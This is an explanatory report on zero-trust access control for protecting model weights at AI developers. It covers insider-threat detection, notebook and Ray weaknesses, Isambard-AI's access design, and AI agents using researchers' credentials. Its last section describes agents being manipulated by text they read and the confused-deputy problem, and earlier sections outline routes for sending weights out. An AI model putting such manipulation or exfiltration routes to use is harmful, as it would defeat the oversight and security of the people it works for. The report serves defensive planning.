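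Newer tests suggest that CERT is also too easy. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) cites results from the Chimera project, in which existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.83 on the project's simulated companies and 0.99 on CERT. F1 combines the share of insiders found with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect score is 1. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) treats CERT as a controlled experiment, not as evidence of how a detector would perform in a company. Its model detected short attacks mainly from whether any activity occurred, while the amount of activity helped only with longer attacks. A rule that counts records, like the one for NIST's clerk, could therefore miss a quick theft.

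Language models can read messages and logs together, but some produce many false alarms. *OrgForge-IT* simulates 51 days at a company with three insiders, one of them merely careless. Flynt tested ten models, and some that were equally accurate in their final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how many innocent records they had flagged earlier. In one scenario, an attacker tricks an employee by phone and then logs in as that person, and the weaker models detected the attack but blamed the employee.

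*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two models, both now old, on 381 normal logs and four that contained threats. Both models found all four threats, but GPT-4o wrongly flagged slightly more than 10% of the normal logs, or around 40 false alarms. A program that labeled every log safe would have been 99% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure when threats are rare.

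The Google test comes closest to the conditions at a frontier developer. Fifteen employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, while Facade monitored more than 100,000 people to try to detect them. One of the four scenarios was about AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Investigating ten employees a day would have kept the false-alarm rate below 0.01%, but analysts would have caught only three or four of the 15 attackers.

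A developer should expect worse results than Google's against the people who can most easily steal its weights. The volunteers in Google's test went outside their own field, and Kantchelian and colleagues state that Facade can't detect someone who misuses files directly related to their job. A pretraining researcher who copies pretraining checkpoints fits that description. The test covered documents, database tables and internal web requests. Applying the method to commands typed on a machine, which make up much of a researcher's day, is still an open problem because commands often don't clearly identify a resource. Facade also doesn't apply to service accounts or AI agents, since it depends on meetings, managers and other signs of who a person works with.

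### The privacy cost

To detect unusual behaviour, a company has to record normal behaviour, including that of employees who have done nothing wrong. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic a zero-trust system logs may contain private information. They suggest that organisations identify the risks, inform users and obtain consent, for example through a banner on the login page.

A researcher who has to accept a banner to reach the cluster can hardly refuse, so the banner works better as a notice than as consent. NIST's *Privacy Considerations*, from the 2025 guidelines, considers consent appropriate only when people can reasonably be expected to assess and accept the risk. It also bars login providers from making people agree to additional uses of their data in order to log in. These guidelines are for federal systems, but a private company could adopt the same limit, for instance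 by barring managers from using security logs to see who worked at the weekend.

Google's Facade system uses only meetings that are visible to the whole company and excludes personal accounts and general browsing. Its designers also check that it does not flag certain categories of employees too often, and they explain the method to staff.

Some monitoring adds so little to detection that a company could leave it out. In the CERT test by Kausar and colleagues, adding evidence from email raised the F1 score for finding insiders only from 0.671 to 0.675. Email evidence alone found 60% of the insiders, so it apparently overlapped with much of the evidence in the other logs.

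Employees who are flagged may also get an unreliable explanation of why. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) found that the features a detector identifies as suspicious depend on whom it compares the person with. One of its two CERT datasets has only five insiders, so the result may not hold widely. Still, before telling a researcher that the system flagged them for working late, an investigator should check whether a different comparison would have produced another reason.

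## Shared research notebooks

Google's Facade detector doesn't cover the commands people type on a machine, and at an AI developer, people run many of those commands in notebooks. A company can check who opens a notebook, but it has much less control over what the code does afterwards.

### How a notebook runs code

A notebook page divides its code into blocks called cells. A notebook server on a remote machine stores the document and passes messages between the page and a separate process on that machine, which runs the code. Jupyter calls this process a kernel, but it is unrelated to an operating system kernel.

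Suppose the researcher testing a new data ordering wants a chart of a small model's errors. They type a few lines of code into a cell and click "Run". The browser sends the code to the server, which passes it to the process. The process reads the log file, draws the chart and returns it by the same route. The process also keeps its variables in memory so that later cells can use them. If a cell loads a model, the weights normally stay in memory after the researcher closes the browser, until someone stops the process or a time limit ends it.

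Organisations with many users often run notebooks through JupyterHub, which *Delivering Science as a Service* (2026) describes as a hub that starts single-user notebook servers and relays traffic to them. JupyterHub also handles logins, so it is the obvious place to enforce access policy.

But the hub can't determine whether code is safe to run. It receives a cell that draws a chart and a cell that copies a folder of checkpoints to an outside server in the same way, as text to pass to the process that runs them. A filter could block some suspicious commands, but a program can assemble commands as it runs or download more code. The operating system checks each file the process opens, but only against the permissions of the researcher's account. The process can therefore open any file the researcher can, use any token in those files, and connect to any machine the network allows.

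This fits poorly with tenet 3, under which access to one resource shouldn't carry over to another. Extra logins during the session don't help much, because the code has the same access before and after the researcher taps a security key. Imported libraries have that access too, including any compromised package like those in the TanStack attack.

A company can limit the damage by running each notebook under an account that can access only one project's files. It can also have the storage gateway require separate approval for each saved model. But once the researcher has that approval, any code in the notebook can use it.

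### What people share when they share a notebook

Researchers use the phrase "sharing a notebook" for several quite different things.

| What the owner shares | What the colleague gets | Whose identity the colleague's actions carry |
|---|---|---|
| The document | Code, text and saved results | The colleague's |
| The running process | Everything in its memory, and the ability to run code | The owner's |
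| The server | The owner's files and processes, and usually a terminal | The owner's |
| A storage folder | The files in it | The colleague's |

Sharing only the notebook document gives away the least access, although its saved output may include a token that a cell printed. Most of the risk falls on the colleague who receives it. If a new employee sends a notebook to someone with access to unreleased weights, and that person runs it, the code can read weights that the new employee can't.

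When a notebook runs in a shared process or server, its owner takes the risk. If a visitor deletes a checkpoint from the owner's notebook, the storage system records the owner's name. A detector that looks for unusual behaviour would compare the visitor's actions with the owner's profile. Any approval the owner has for model weights also covers the visitor, without the knowledge of the people who gave it.

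In a shared folder, each person opens files under their own account, so the logs are accurate unless the folder holds code. Anyone who can change a library in the folder can run code under the account of every colleague who imports that library.

A developer that wants to decide access person by person should give each person their own process, even when two of them are editing the same document. It should also let fewer people change shared libraries than can change shared data.

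### Weaknesses in the notebook software

*Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), a study of bugs and vulnerabilities, found security problems in the software that runs notebooks but none in the notebook documents themselves. Developers designed that software for one person on one computer, but many organisations now run it on corporate networks, in the cloud or on shared platforms, where more attackers can reach it.

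The study found common web vulnerabilities, including cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run inside a page the victim trusts. One flaw, CVE-2024-43805, allowed this when someone opened a malicious notebook in JupyterLab, the standard notebook interface. The script runs in a browser that is already logged in, so the login check doesn't stop it. Because a notebook page can send code to the server to run, such a script may gain much more access than it would on an ordinary website. The colleague in the table could trigger this kind of attack just by opening a shared document.

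A cross-site request forgery attack uses a malicious website to make a researcher's browser send requests to the notebook server, which may accept them because the browser is logged in.

The study also describes a tension between security and convenience. One software change suppressed encryption warnings on individual users' servers. The warnings are presumably a nuisance where a hub already encrypts the traffic, but without them a user may not notice that a server's traffic is unencrypted.

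Large clusters pose another problem because a researcher may start a notebook server by hand on a machine with no hub in front of it. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) describes the San Diego Supercomputer Center's solution, a proxy that encrypts the connection between the browser and the centre and requires a token. Users get a secure connection without having to set one up. The proxy protects access to the notebook but does not limit what the code inside can do.

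### How people get into Isambard-AI

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI, a research supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 superchips, each combining an NVIDIA GPU with a main processor. Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of British machines for universities, public bodies and companies. According to Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, the government spent £225 million on it, and it ranks 15th in the world.

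The designers published their zero-trust plan in 2024, when only the first 168 superchips were in use. As Alam, Woods and colleagues, in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, explain, the plan combines the zones of NIST's SP 800-223 with federated login, in which a user's own institution confirms who they are. The plan follows different kinds of users through the system. With details from BriCS's current instructions, a researcher's route to a notebook looks like this:

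1. The principal investigator, who leads the project, invites the researcher. Nobody else on the project can do this, according to BriCS. Most additions get automatic approval, but BriCS reviews a few by hand and expects to finish within 72 hours.
2. The researcher logs in with a university account. MyAccessID, a European identity service, passes the result to Isambard's own identity broker. BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy* adds that users may have to set up a second factor.
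3. Isambard checks its own access lists to see which projects the researcher belongs to. Short-lived tokens then tell each service what role the researcher has.
4. On the page described in BriCS's *JupyterHub* guide, the researcher chooses a project, a time limit and up to four superchips.
5. The scheduler starts the notebook server on a GPU machine, as it would any other job, and the browser connects to it.

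The last connection uses a reverse tunnel. A program inside the facility connects outward to an entry point in the public cloud, and the browser's requests travel back through that connection. The GPU machine never has to accept a connection from the internet, so an attacker scanning for open notebook servers won't find it.

Researchers who prefer to type commands can use SSH, an encrypted connection to a remote machine. They log in through the same identity system and receive a certificate valid for 12 hours, according to BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* guide. They then pass through a relay machine to a login machine.

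Administrators use a different login service from other users and reach the management zone through a private network. Each has an administrator account separate from their ordinary user account, with powers that depend on their role. There is no global administrator account, so an intruder who steals one administrator's credentials doesn't get control of everything. Logs from the different parts go to a central monitoring system, and an outside security company helps with the monitoring. The design also includes an external cut-off switch, but blocking access would not by itself stop code already running on the GPUs.

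Federated login means BriCS doesn't have to store users' passwords. If a university closes the account of someone who leaves, that person can no longer log in to Isambard, even if the project's leader forgets to remove them. But BriCS then depends on many universities to identify people properly and close old accounts promptly.

In *What Isambard has learned from the cloud*, Williams writes that authentication happens entirely off-site and authorization happens locally. He acknowledges that the team had to consider how internet traffic might cause management of the machines to fail, and that it runs some systems on-site because managing them from the cloud would be too slow.

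### Isambard-AI since its launch

The full machine officially started in July 2025. Alam (2026) reported in *AIRRPORT* that its access portal had handled about 900 projects and 2,000 users by February 2026. The portal also supports compliance checks and audits on demand. Similar procedures for sensitive data were still in progress.

Once a project is approved, the portal sets up accounts, storage and permissions in seconds, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. BriCS has released its certificate software and other access tools as open source, and other organisations already reuse them. Automation will matter more as AIRR grows. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the government has committed to making AIRR twenty times its 2025 size by 2030.

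### Where the checks stop

Isambard-AI follows tenet 3 quite well at login. A person who works on two projects has a separate user ID for each, and a notebook starts with the storage of the project they selected. An intruder in that notebook can't open the other project's private files. If each user belonged to one project, the 900 projects averaged a little over two users each, so most people share their private project files with very few others.

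BriCS applies Tenet 5, on the condition of devices, only weakly, even at login. Its login instructions include no check of the researcher's laptop, which usually belongs to a university or company that BriCS doesn't control. Malware on the laptop could wait for the researcher to log in and then use the open notebook.

Tenet 6 is no longer applied once a session has started. SSH checks a certificate when the connection opens, and the connection can continue after the certificate expires. BriCS closes a command-line session only after 24 hours without input, which is twice the life of the certificate. It bans sessions that keep running after the user disconnects, because they would "bypass this security boundary", and its staff may end them without warning. The ban depends partly on users obeying it, which an intruder presumably would not do.

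Jobs can outlast a certificate as well. *Placing the Control Plane* (Wright, Day and colleagues, 2026) gives Isambard-AI's limit for a single job as 24 hours. If a researcher gets a certificate at 9 a.m. and submits a 24-hour job just before 9 p.m., the job can run until almost 9 p.m. the next day, nearly 36 hours after the login. If the researcher's university closes their account in that time, nothing in the published instructions suggests the job would stop. The limit is still much better than allowing a month-long run with no check on the person responsible.

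Inside the notebook, least privilege applies only at the project level, so the code can read the project's whole storage area even if the researcher needs only one dataset. BriCS's *Storage spaces* guide recommends the shared project folder for software environments as well as data, and all members can write to its top level by default. Depending on the permissions of the folders inside it, one member could change a library that the others run. Every user of the system can read a separate public area, so a checkpoint saved there by mistake would be open to all of them.

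Tenet 2 requires protection for all communication, and here the two ways to open a notebook differ. JupyterHub serves only the larger part of Isambard-AI. Elsewhere, researchers follow the manual method in BriCS's *Jupyter Notebooks* guide:

1. The researcher submits a job that starts a notebook server on a GPU machine. The server listens on the cluster fabric.
2. The server creates a token and prints it in the job's output file, as part of a web address.
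3. The researcher opens an SSH tunnel from the laptop to the server, by way of a login machine.
4. The browser connects through the tunnel and presents the token.

SSH encrypts the traffic as far as the login machine. The guide's web addresses begin with "http" rather than "https", so the notebook software doesn't encrypt the traffic from there across the fabric. The token may also be visible to colleagues, because job output commonly goes in the user's home folder, which other project members can open by default, though the permissions on an individual file may stop them from reading it. Isambard's rules forbid using another person's account, but a colleague who copied the token could run code under the researcher's identity, and the logs would record the researcher's name.

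The code can probably also send data out. Wright and colleagues trained a small model across Isambard-AI and two other British supercomputers. Each machine kept its own training data and sent model updates to a coordinating server in Amazon's cloud. The supercomputers accepted no incoming connections for this, but jobs on their GPU or CPU nodes opened outgoing ones. Unless the operators made an exception for the experiment, a dishonest user could presumably send a model's weights out in the same way. Encrypting the connection and checking the server's identity, as the team did, wouldn't help if the user chose the destination.

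BriCS has made more progress on separating jobs that use the fabric. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, tested the Slingshot fabric's numbered virtual networks with Kubernetes on Isambard-AI. Two programs on the same virtual network could communicate, but they lost contact when the team changed the network number for one of them. A third program tried to listen in with identifiers copied from one of the others, but the system refused the connection.

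The separation itself added no meaningful delay. Kubernetes increased the delay for small messages from about 2.2 to 3.1 microseconds, with or without the separation. The team also ran a language model with 405 billion parameters across two machines, and the isolated version produced about three times as many tokens per second as BriCS's standard set-up. Watson and colleagues attribute this to accidental improvements in their configuration rather than to isolation, but the result suggests that isolation needn't slow models down. The number of isolated programs is limited because each uses one of only three resource pools that a network card offers to users.

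These tests were preliminary and covered a small group of machines set aside for Kubernetes. They show that one user's job can't easily listen to another user's. A researcher's notebook still has full access to that researcher's project.

### An open facility and a company's secret weights

Isambard-AI's operators can accept some of these gaps because most of the work there isn't meant to stay secret. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, as they stood in April 2026, require users to make their results freely available and allow government work only up to OFFICIAL, the lowest British classification. Users with material marked OFFICIAL SENSITIVE must apply their own confidentiality controls, because the facility doesn't do so automatically. Each user's institution is responsible for all activity under its accounts, including activity it didn't authorise.

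A frontier developer couldn't hand over responsibility in this way, because it would suffer the loss itself. If someone copies a model from Isambard-AI a month before its planned publication, its makers lose little. But a company that loses its unreleased weights can't get them back, whatever its contract with the researcher says.

Unlike BriCS, the company employs its users, can require them to use laptops it manages, and can run a single login service for all of them, so it could meet tenet 5 much better. But a project at a large AI developer may have a hundred members rather than two. If the company copied Isambard's rule that a notebook gets the whole project's storage, one compromised notebook could expose every checkpoint the pretraining team had saved.

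Scientists at a national facility have to take their results home, so the operators can't simply block large outbound transfers. An AI developer has less reason to let a notebook send terabytes to the internet, so it could block most destinations, as OpenAI did on its research supercomputers in 2024.

Some users of Isambard-AI now have needs closer to a company's, including the firm Covill (2026) describes in *AI firm uses Bristol supercomputer to train UK-controlled model for sensitive sectors*. The April terms ruled out commercial use, so such firms presumably work under separate agreements. Watson and colleagues also want to provide isolated model hosting for users at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

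For medical records and other sensitive data, Watson and colleagues set up a stricter arrangement called FRIDGE. Researchers work in a secure environment at their own institution and send jobs to a cluster on Isambard-AI that has no direct public connection. A proxy passes requests to the cluster, which encrypts its stored data, and the results return to the secure environment. The institution still controls who has access and which data they use.

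An AI developer could use the same approach for its weights. Researchers would write and test code in a notebook with a small model, then send the code as a job to an isolated cluster that holds the large model. This resembles RAND's suggestion of a server that limits how much data can leave it. The approach would work well for planned evaluations but would frustrate researchers who need to see one result before deciding what to try next, because an afternoon with 50 short cells would become 50 separate jobs.

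FRIDGE's designers acknowledge that jobs using the fast fabric currently run with broad privileges on the machines. Watson and colleagues call this "a broad attack surface" that undermines the cluster's isolation, and they suggest stricter rules on what each job may do. In November 2026, BriCS was still developing the Kubernetes service that would support such environments, according to Wright and colleagues.

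## Infrastructure that changes faster than access policy

Isambard-AI's portal can set up an approved project in seconds because most projects need much the same accounts, storage and permissions. At a frontier developer, a team may need something no existing rule covers, such as a new kind of job. A zero-trust policy engine needs information about that job before it can let the job read anything.

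### Why NIST starts with an inventory

Rose and colleagues tell organisations to survey their subjects, assets and workflows before moving any work to zero trust. Subjects include automated accounts as well as people, and assets include programs and digital certificates as well as laptops. A workflow is a task and everything it depends on, such as the steps that lead from training data to a saved model.

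If the policy engine's information is incomplete, it usually blocks legitimate work. A perimeter-based network has the opposite problem, because any new machine inside the boundary works immediately.

Shadow IT, meaning equipment or software that an organisation owns but doesn't centrally manage, is especially likely to stop working. Rose and colleagues accept that a complete list of assets may be impossible, so they recommend building the ability to identify and assess new assets quickly. At an AI developer, this ability probably matters more than the original list, which could be out of date within days.

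After completing the inventory, the organisation moves one workflow at a time to zero trust. NIST suggests starting with a low-risk workflow that has a known group of users, such as purchasing, and leaving email for later. It expects the rules for a workflow to change less often once they have settled. After a major software update or a reorganisation, the organisation has to evaluate the workflow again, but it only needs to update the affected parts of the inventory. An office might have to do this a few times a year, while a research team can change its systems enough to require it every week.

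### Three new things in one week

Suppose the new ordering of training data works well on a small model, and a team of four wants to try it on a larger one. On Monday they write a service that scores each document by difficulty. On Tuesday the service produces a dataset sorted by those scores. On Thursday the team submits a new type of training job, which gets fresh scores from the service as the model improves.

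These additions need at least five permissions. The service has to read the original documents and write the new dataset, and the job has to read that dataset, call the service and write checkpoints. But the company's inventory doesn't list the service, the dataset or the job type. The policy engine therefore refuses the service's first request, since the service has no registered workload identity. The dataset has no sensitivity label yet, which would also cause a problem.

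The team may discover the missing permissions one at a time. For example, the job has to read the data and train for a while before anyone notices that it can't write checkpoints. If a security engineer needs one working day to fix each of the five permissions, the fixes take a full week, as long as the work itself.

The team could avoid the wait by running everything under an existing account that can read all the pretraining data. The policy engine would recognise the account and approve the requests, but the scoring service would have far more access than it needs and still wouldn't appear in the inventory. A slow process for changing the rules can therefore create more shadow IT.

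If the experiment fails, the team moves on, but the service keeps its permissions until somebody removes them. An intruder who finds the abandoned service can use it to read the training data.

### Keeping the rules in step

With infrastructure as code, engineers describe services, storage and permissions in text files, and an automated pipeline creates what the files describe. The team would put the scoring service, its owner, the dataset's label and all five permissions into a single change, which a colleague could review in one sitting. The same change would update the inventory, and deleting the entries later would remove the service and its permissions together. This works only for things that people create through the pipeline, so a server that a researcher starts by hand would still be missing from the inventory.

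Admission rules check a job before it starts. A company might reject any job that has no named owner, uses an unlabelled dataset or asks for administrator rights on its machine. These rules refer to a job's properties rather than a list of known jobs, so they also work for new job types. The check can report every missing item at once, before the job occupies any GPUs. It can't detect malicious code in a properly labelled job.

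A default policy governs access to a new resource until someone writes a specific rule for it. Borchert and colleagues recommend denying access by default and then granting each subject the least it needs. For low-risk work, a developer could relax this by letting the creator's project use a new dataset immediately, without asking anyone, while blocking everyone else and all outbound connections. A dataset made from confidential documents should inherit their label, because otherwise copying the documents would bypass the stricter rules.

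The platform can apply such defaults automatically. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes how the company's AI platform enforces network restrictions on new clusters running Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across many machines. The clusters' security then depends less on each researcher knowing the recommended settings.

NIST also suggests trying new rules in reporting-only mode, in which the policy engine grants most requests but logs the ones the new rules would have refused. It still enforces basic rules, such as refusing anyone who fails the second login factor. A few days of logs could reveal all five of the team's missing permissions without stopping the job. But the trial offers little protection and may record an intruder's activity as normal behaviour. It also misses rare tasks, and a short experiment may end before the trial does. For an unreleased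 frontier model, trying the rules on a small test model first would be safer.

### When exceptions become permanent

Some urgent work will still conflict with the rules, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that exceptions were sometimes vital. If 50 teams at a company each receive one exception a month and none expires, 600 are active after a year and 1,800 after three. If each expires after 30 days, only about 50 are active at any time, few enough for someone to review them all.

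A permanent exception is granted for a good reason, but it still applies even if the team has since disbanded or the service has developed a security flaw. This is close to the trust that zero trust was supposed to remove, except that it relies on a past approval instead of a network address.

Exceptions can also combine to allow access that nobody approved. One might let a notebook server send commands to the scoring service, and another might let the scoring service read every checkpoint. An intruder on the notebook server could then reach the checkpoints through the scoring service. With enough such connections, lateral movement becomes easy again.

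An access exception that expires on day 20 of a 30-day training run could waste the first 20 days. To avoid this, the company could warn the owner in advance, refuse new jobs after the deadline and let the existing run finish under closer monitoring. Renewal should require a current reason, because an expiry date achieves little if the owner can renew the exception with one click.

### How Google moved its staff

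The best-documented precedent among engineers is BeyondCorp, Google's move to zero trust, which began in 2010 according to Saltonstall (2017), in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN, improve security*. Employees' devices could previously connect directly to internal servers, and Google wanted every connection to pass through a gateway that checked both the person and the device. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, call an inventory the primary prerequisite for this kind of access control.

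Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, describe the migration, which ran roughly as follows:

1. Google installed a certificate on each employee device and made the office network check it. A new policy server chose which part of the network each device could join. At first it ran in an audit mode that compared its choices with the old ones, and Google switched it on when few differences remained.
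2. Google built a restricted network alongside the old one instead of tightening the old one server by server. Devices on the new network could reach servers only through gateways.
3. Engineers analysed a sample of the company's traffic to find programs that would fail there. They also put a simulator on employees' devices, which logged any traffic that the new network would block while the devices stayed on the old one.
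4. Software moved a device automatically once its logs showed that it would work. After Google had put its web applications behind the gateway, this process moved over half of all devices within a year.
5. Google then made the new network the default, one site at a time. It exempted people whose jobs depended on programs that it hadn't yet adapted.

Making the new network the default matters most where tools keep changing. Before the switch, every new device started on the old, privileged network, where people could keep creating programs that wouldn't work on the new one. Peck and colleagues considered this unacceptable as a long-term strategy.

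The project's network login system took years to deploy, and several more years passed before the policy server could use the device inventory in its decisions.

Web applications caused the least trouble, and Google already preferred them. Shared network folders failed because their protocol lacked strong encryption and authentication. Google moved people's files to local disks with cloud backup and to services such as Google Drive. Some design software relied so heavily on shared folders that its users needed special solutions. Some Java programs also failed, as did tools that had to contact a licence server, so Google built an encrypted tunnel for programs that couldn't use the ordinary gateway.

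Some essential services were also incompatible. Google temporarily opened access to them from the new network, but only where there was a concrete plan for a compliant replacement. This condition is stricter than an expiry date because someone has to be working on the problem that made the exception necessary.

BeyondCorp shows that a large company of software engineers can make this change and keep working. But it covered laptops and workstations connecting to servers, not GPUs exchanging data with each other. Google could also replace most of its shared folders, whereas a training cluster needs fast storage shared by thousands of machines. In this respect, AI researchers resemble the Google employees who used design software more than the majority who worked in a browser.

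### What NIST found in its laboratory

Borchert and colleagues built their 19 example architectures in stages, as they expected most organisations to do. The first three used existing login and device-security products to protect resources on the premises. The next three added cloud resources, and the final thirteen added approaches such as micro-segmentation.

The team repeatedly had trouble getting the products to work together. It relied on the connections vendors already offered, and many products in the first stage lacked the ones they needed. Two of the early architectures could check the user and the laptop, but not the machine that held the data. In a later one, Forescout's discovery tools could find a problem with a device but could not report it to Microsoft's device manager, so Microsoft's login service could continue to accept some unsafe devices.

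Many of the architectures also had several policy decision points, which usually didn't share information. One might have evidence that a laptop was unsafe while another had evidence that its user was behaving suspiciously. The rules were also scattered, so the guide advises organisations to record each rule and where they have configured it. The research team's five permissions might be spread across the login system, Kubernetes, the storage system and the network. If an engineer later removes them from only three of these, the abandoned service may keep some of its access.

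The guide recommends writing the initial rules with the help of tools that monitor traffic and list who connects to what. The security team then decides which of these connections to allow. This makes the rules less likely to block normal work, but a new type of job has no past traffic on which to base rules.

The laboratory didn't really test that difficulty. Borchert and colleagues built the environment themselves, so they already knew most of what it contained and used the discovery tools largely to confirm it. They covered conventional office technology and left out the risks and policies involved in finding and classifying data. The guide does call zero trust an ongoing process and recommends repeating a set of tests after deployment, including requests that the system should refuse. An AI developer could run such tests automatically whenever someone changes the infrastructure code.

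### Ray and the trusted network

Ray, the framework for which Red Hat supplies default restrictions, shows the risk of research software relying on the network for security. For years, Ray clusters ran the programs they received without requiring a login. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates this as critical. It also records that Anyscale, which maintains Ray, objected that the software was never meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

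Many users didn't provide such a network. In 2024, Oligo Security reported in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* that attackers had broken into thousands of servers, some at least seven months earlier. Because Anyscale disputed the flaw, most scanning tools didn't report it, and many development teams didn't know it affected them.

The number of exposed servers then grew to more than 200,000 in November 2025, according to Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0*. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quoted the company's researchers as saying 230,000. Many belonged to start-ups and research laboratories. The figure counts servers that anyone on the internet could reach, whether or not they had been breached, and includes some decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers used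 captured clusters to mine cryptocurrency.

Keeping Ray off the public internet didn't solve the whole problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a second critical flaw, which meant a malicious website could run code through Ray using a developer's browser. A firewall at the boundary offered little protection because the browser was already inside the trusted network. A less severe flaw followed in February 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), some functions for deleting jobs and shutting down services required no login by default.

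Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) reports that the US agency CISA confirmed in August 2026 that attackers were using the browser flaw. It adds that organisations may struggle to find their copies of Ray, because researchers often install it as a Python package rather than as a separate application. A company could therefore have Ray on dozens of machines without recording it in its inventory.

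Ray has since moved away from relying on the network alone. Version 2.52 introduced an optional login token in 2025. Someone reported the off-by-default setting as a new vulnerability, but NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the report was rejected, partly because the setting fit the product's security model. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turned the token on by default for clusters on a single machine, and according to its development documentation as of late November 2026, version 2.61 extends this default to every cluster.

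The token should stop most strangers who find an exposed cluster, but it falls well short of zero trust. Everyone who uses a cluster shares one token, so it can't limit one researcher to one dataset. The token also never expires, and it is sent in plain text unless the operator adds encryption.

The new default could also interrupt legitimate work. From version 2.61, every machine in a cluster and every program that connects to it needs the same token, and those without it fail. Operators who know where all their clusters are can distribute tokens before they upgrade, but a team with an unregistered cluster may learn of the change only when its jobs stop. One setting turns off the token requirement, and a team close to a deadline might use it and never turn the requirement back on.

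### The cost to researchers

Researchers make progress by trying many ideas, so short delays can add up, and a refusal at the wrong moment may make someone drop an idea. The delays OpenAI reported after the Hugging Face break-in are the most direct evidence of this at a frontier developer. But an emergency response caused those delays, and OpenAI didn't publish how many hours or experiments it lost.

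Google's experience suggests that a gradual change can cause much less disruption. BeyondCorp initially caused 0.8% of technical support cases and later 0.3%, and Peck and colleagues report 30% fewer support issues than with similar large changes at Google. Employees no longer needed a VPN to use internal web applications from outside the office. The team roughly estimated that the productivity gains easily outweighed the project's cost. *BeyondCorp 5* (2017) adds that explaining the system during training had almost eliminated new employees' support requests about remote access.

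These figures come from Google's own staff, and they count support cases, not lost time. Someone who waits an hour for access, or finds a way around the rule, may never contact support. Much of the gain came from dropping the VPN, but dropping it would do little for a researcher whose compute job can't read a new dataset. Borchert and colleagues list the fear of a worse user experience among the obstacles to zero trust, but their demonstrations tested whether the systems made the right decisions, not how long people waited.

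No published survey or measurement seems to show how much time researchers at frontier AI developers lose to access controls. If 500 researchers each lose ten minutes a week, the company loses about 83 hours a week, or roughly the working time of two full-time employees. If a job holding 1,000 GPUs waits two hours for a permission, it wastes 2,000 GPU-hours, which is a good reason to check permissions before assigning the GPUs.

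A developer could measure much of this from its own logs by comparing when each request was refused with when the same person or job finally got access. It would also need to ask researchers which experiments they gave up, because the logs don't show whether a request that nobody repeated was still needed.

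## AI agents that act with a researcher's credentials

At a frontier developer, many requests for access now come from AI agents. A researcher gives an agent a goal, such as finding out why last night's training run failed, and the agent chooses which files to open, which commands to run and which jobs to submit. It often works from the researcher's notebook or terminal. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional approaches to access and monitoring by early April.

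Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human entities as subjects, so in principle all seven tenets apply to agents. But access rules usually deal with ordinary programs and people, and agents behave differently from both. An ordinary program does much the same thing every time it runs, so an engineer can list the permissions it needs. A person is less predictable, but works slowly and can tap a security key when the policy engine requires more proof of identity. An agent chooses its own steps, works at the speed of software and can't tap a security key.

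### NIST's warning from 2020

SP 800-207 has about half a page on software agents, which covers agents that manage security, for instance by changing access rules in place of a human administrator, and not agents that do research. Rose and colleagues described authenticating such agents as an open issue. They expected that an agent might face weaker authentication than a person, such as needing only an API key (a fixed string of characters that a program presents) where a person would also need a second factor.

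They saw that an attacker could exploit this by obtaining the agent's credentials and impersonating it. An attacker who could only interact with the agent might also trick it into doing something the attacker had no permission to do.

Research agents read code, datasets, web pages and colleagues' notes, and text from any of these can influence what an agent does next. An attacker who controls some of that text may not need a password, because the agent is already logged in with the researcher's credentials.

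Requiring agents to log in again, as tenet 6 allows, doesn't work well either. Suppose a researcher runs 20 agents for eight hours and each must log in again every half hour. The researcher would have to tap a security key 320 times, or once every 90 seconds, and would soon stop checking what each tap approved. The company would probably exempt the agents instead, which leads to the weaker authentication that NIST described.

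### Whose authority an agent uses

Suppose a researcher belongs to three projects and can read 200 model checkpoints. The researcher asks an agent to explain why one run suddenly got worse, a task that needs two checkpoints, one folder of logs and one code repository.

An agent started from a notebook uses the researcher's credentials by default, which is also the easiest arrangement. The agent can then read all 200 models. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that shared file systems on research clusters are typically organised by user, not by project, so an agent started for one project can also open the user's files from others. Like a visitor in a shared notebook, the agent can also use any approvals the researcher holds, and the logs contain only the researcher's name.

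A company can instead give the agent its own account, with a workload identity or something similar. The logs then show which actions were the agent's, and the company can withdraw its access without locking out the researcher. Deciding what the account should cover is difficult, because an agent that serves the whole pretraining team needs access to everything any member might ask about. A new employee who isn't allowed to open an unreleased model could ask the agent to test it and report the results, and the storage system would receive a valid request from a permitted account. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. It is close to the trick NIST warned about, although the new employee may mean no harm.

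With delegated authority, the agent has its own identity but gets a separate credential for each task. The credential names both the agent and the researcher, lists the access the task requires, and expires when the task should be finished. The policy engine approves a request only if it is on the list and the researcher would be allowed to make it. In the example, the agent could read two models instead of 200. The new employee couldn't get extra access by asking an agent, because the agent could never do more than the employee could. If the agent starts other agents to help, it can pass on part of its list but can't add to it.

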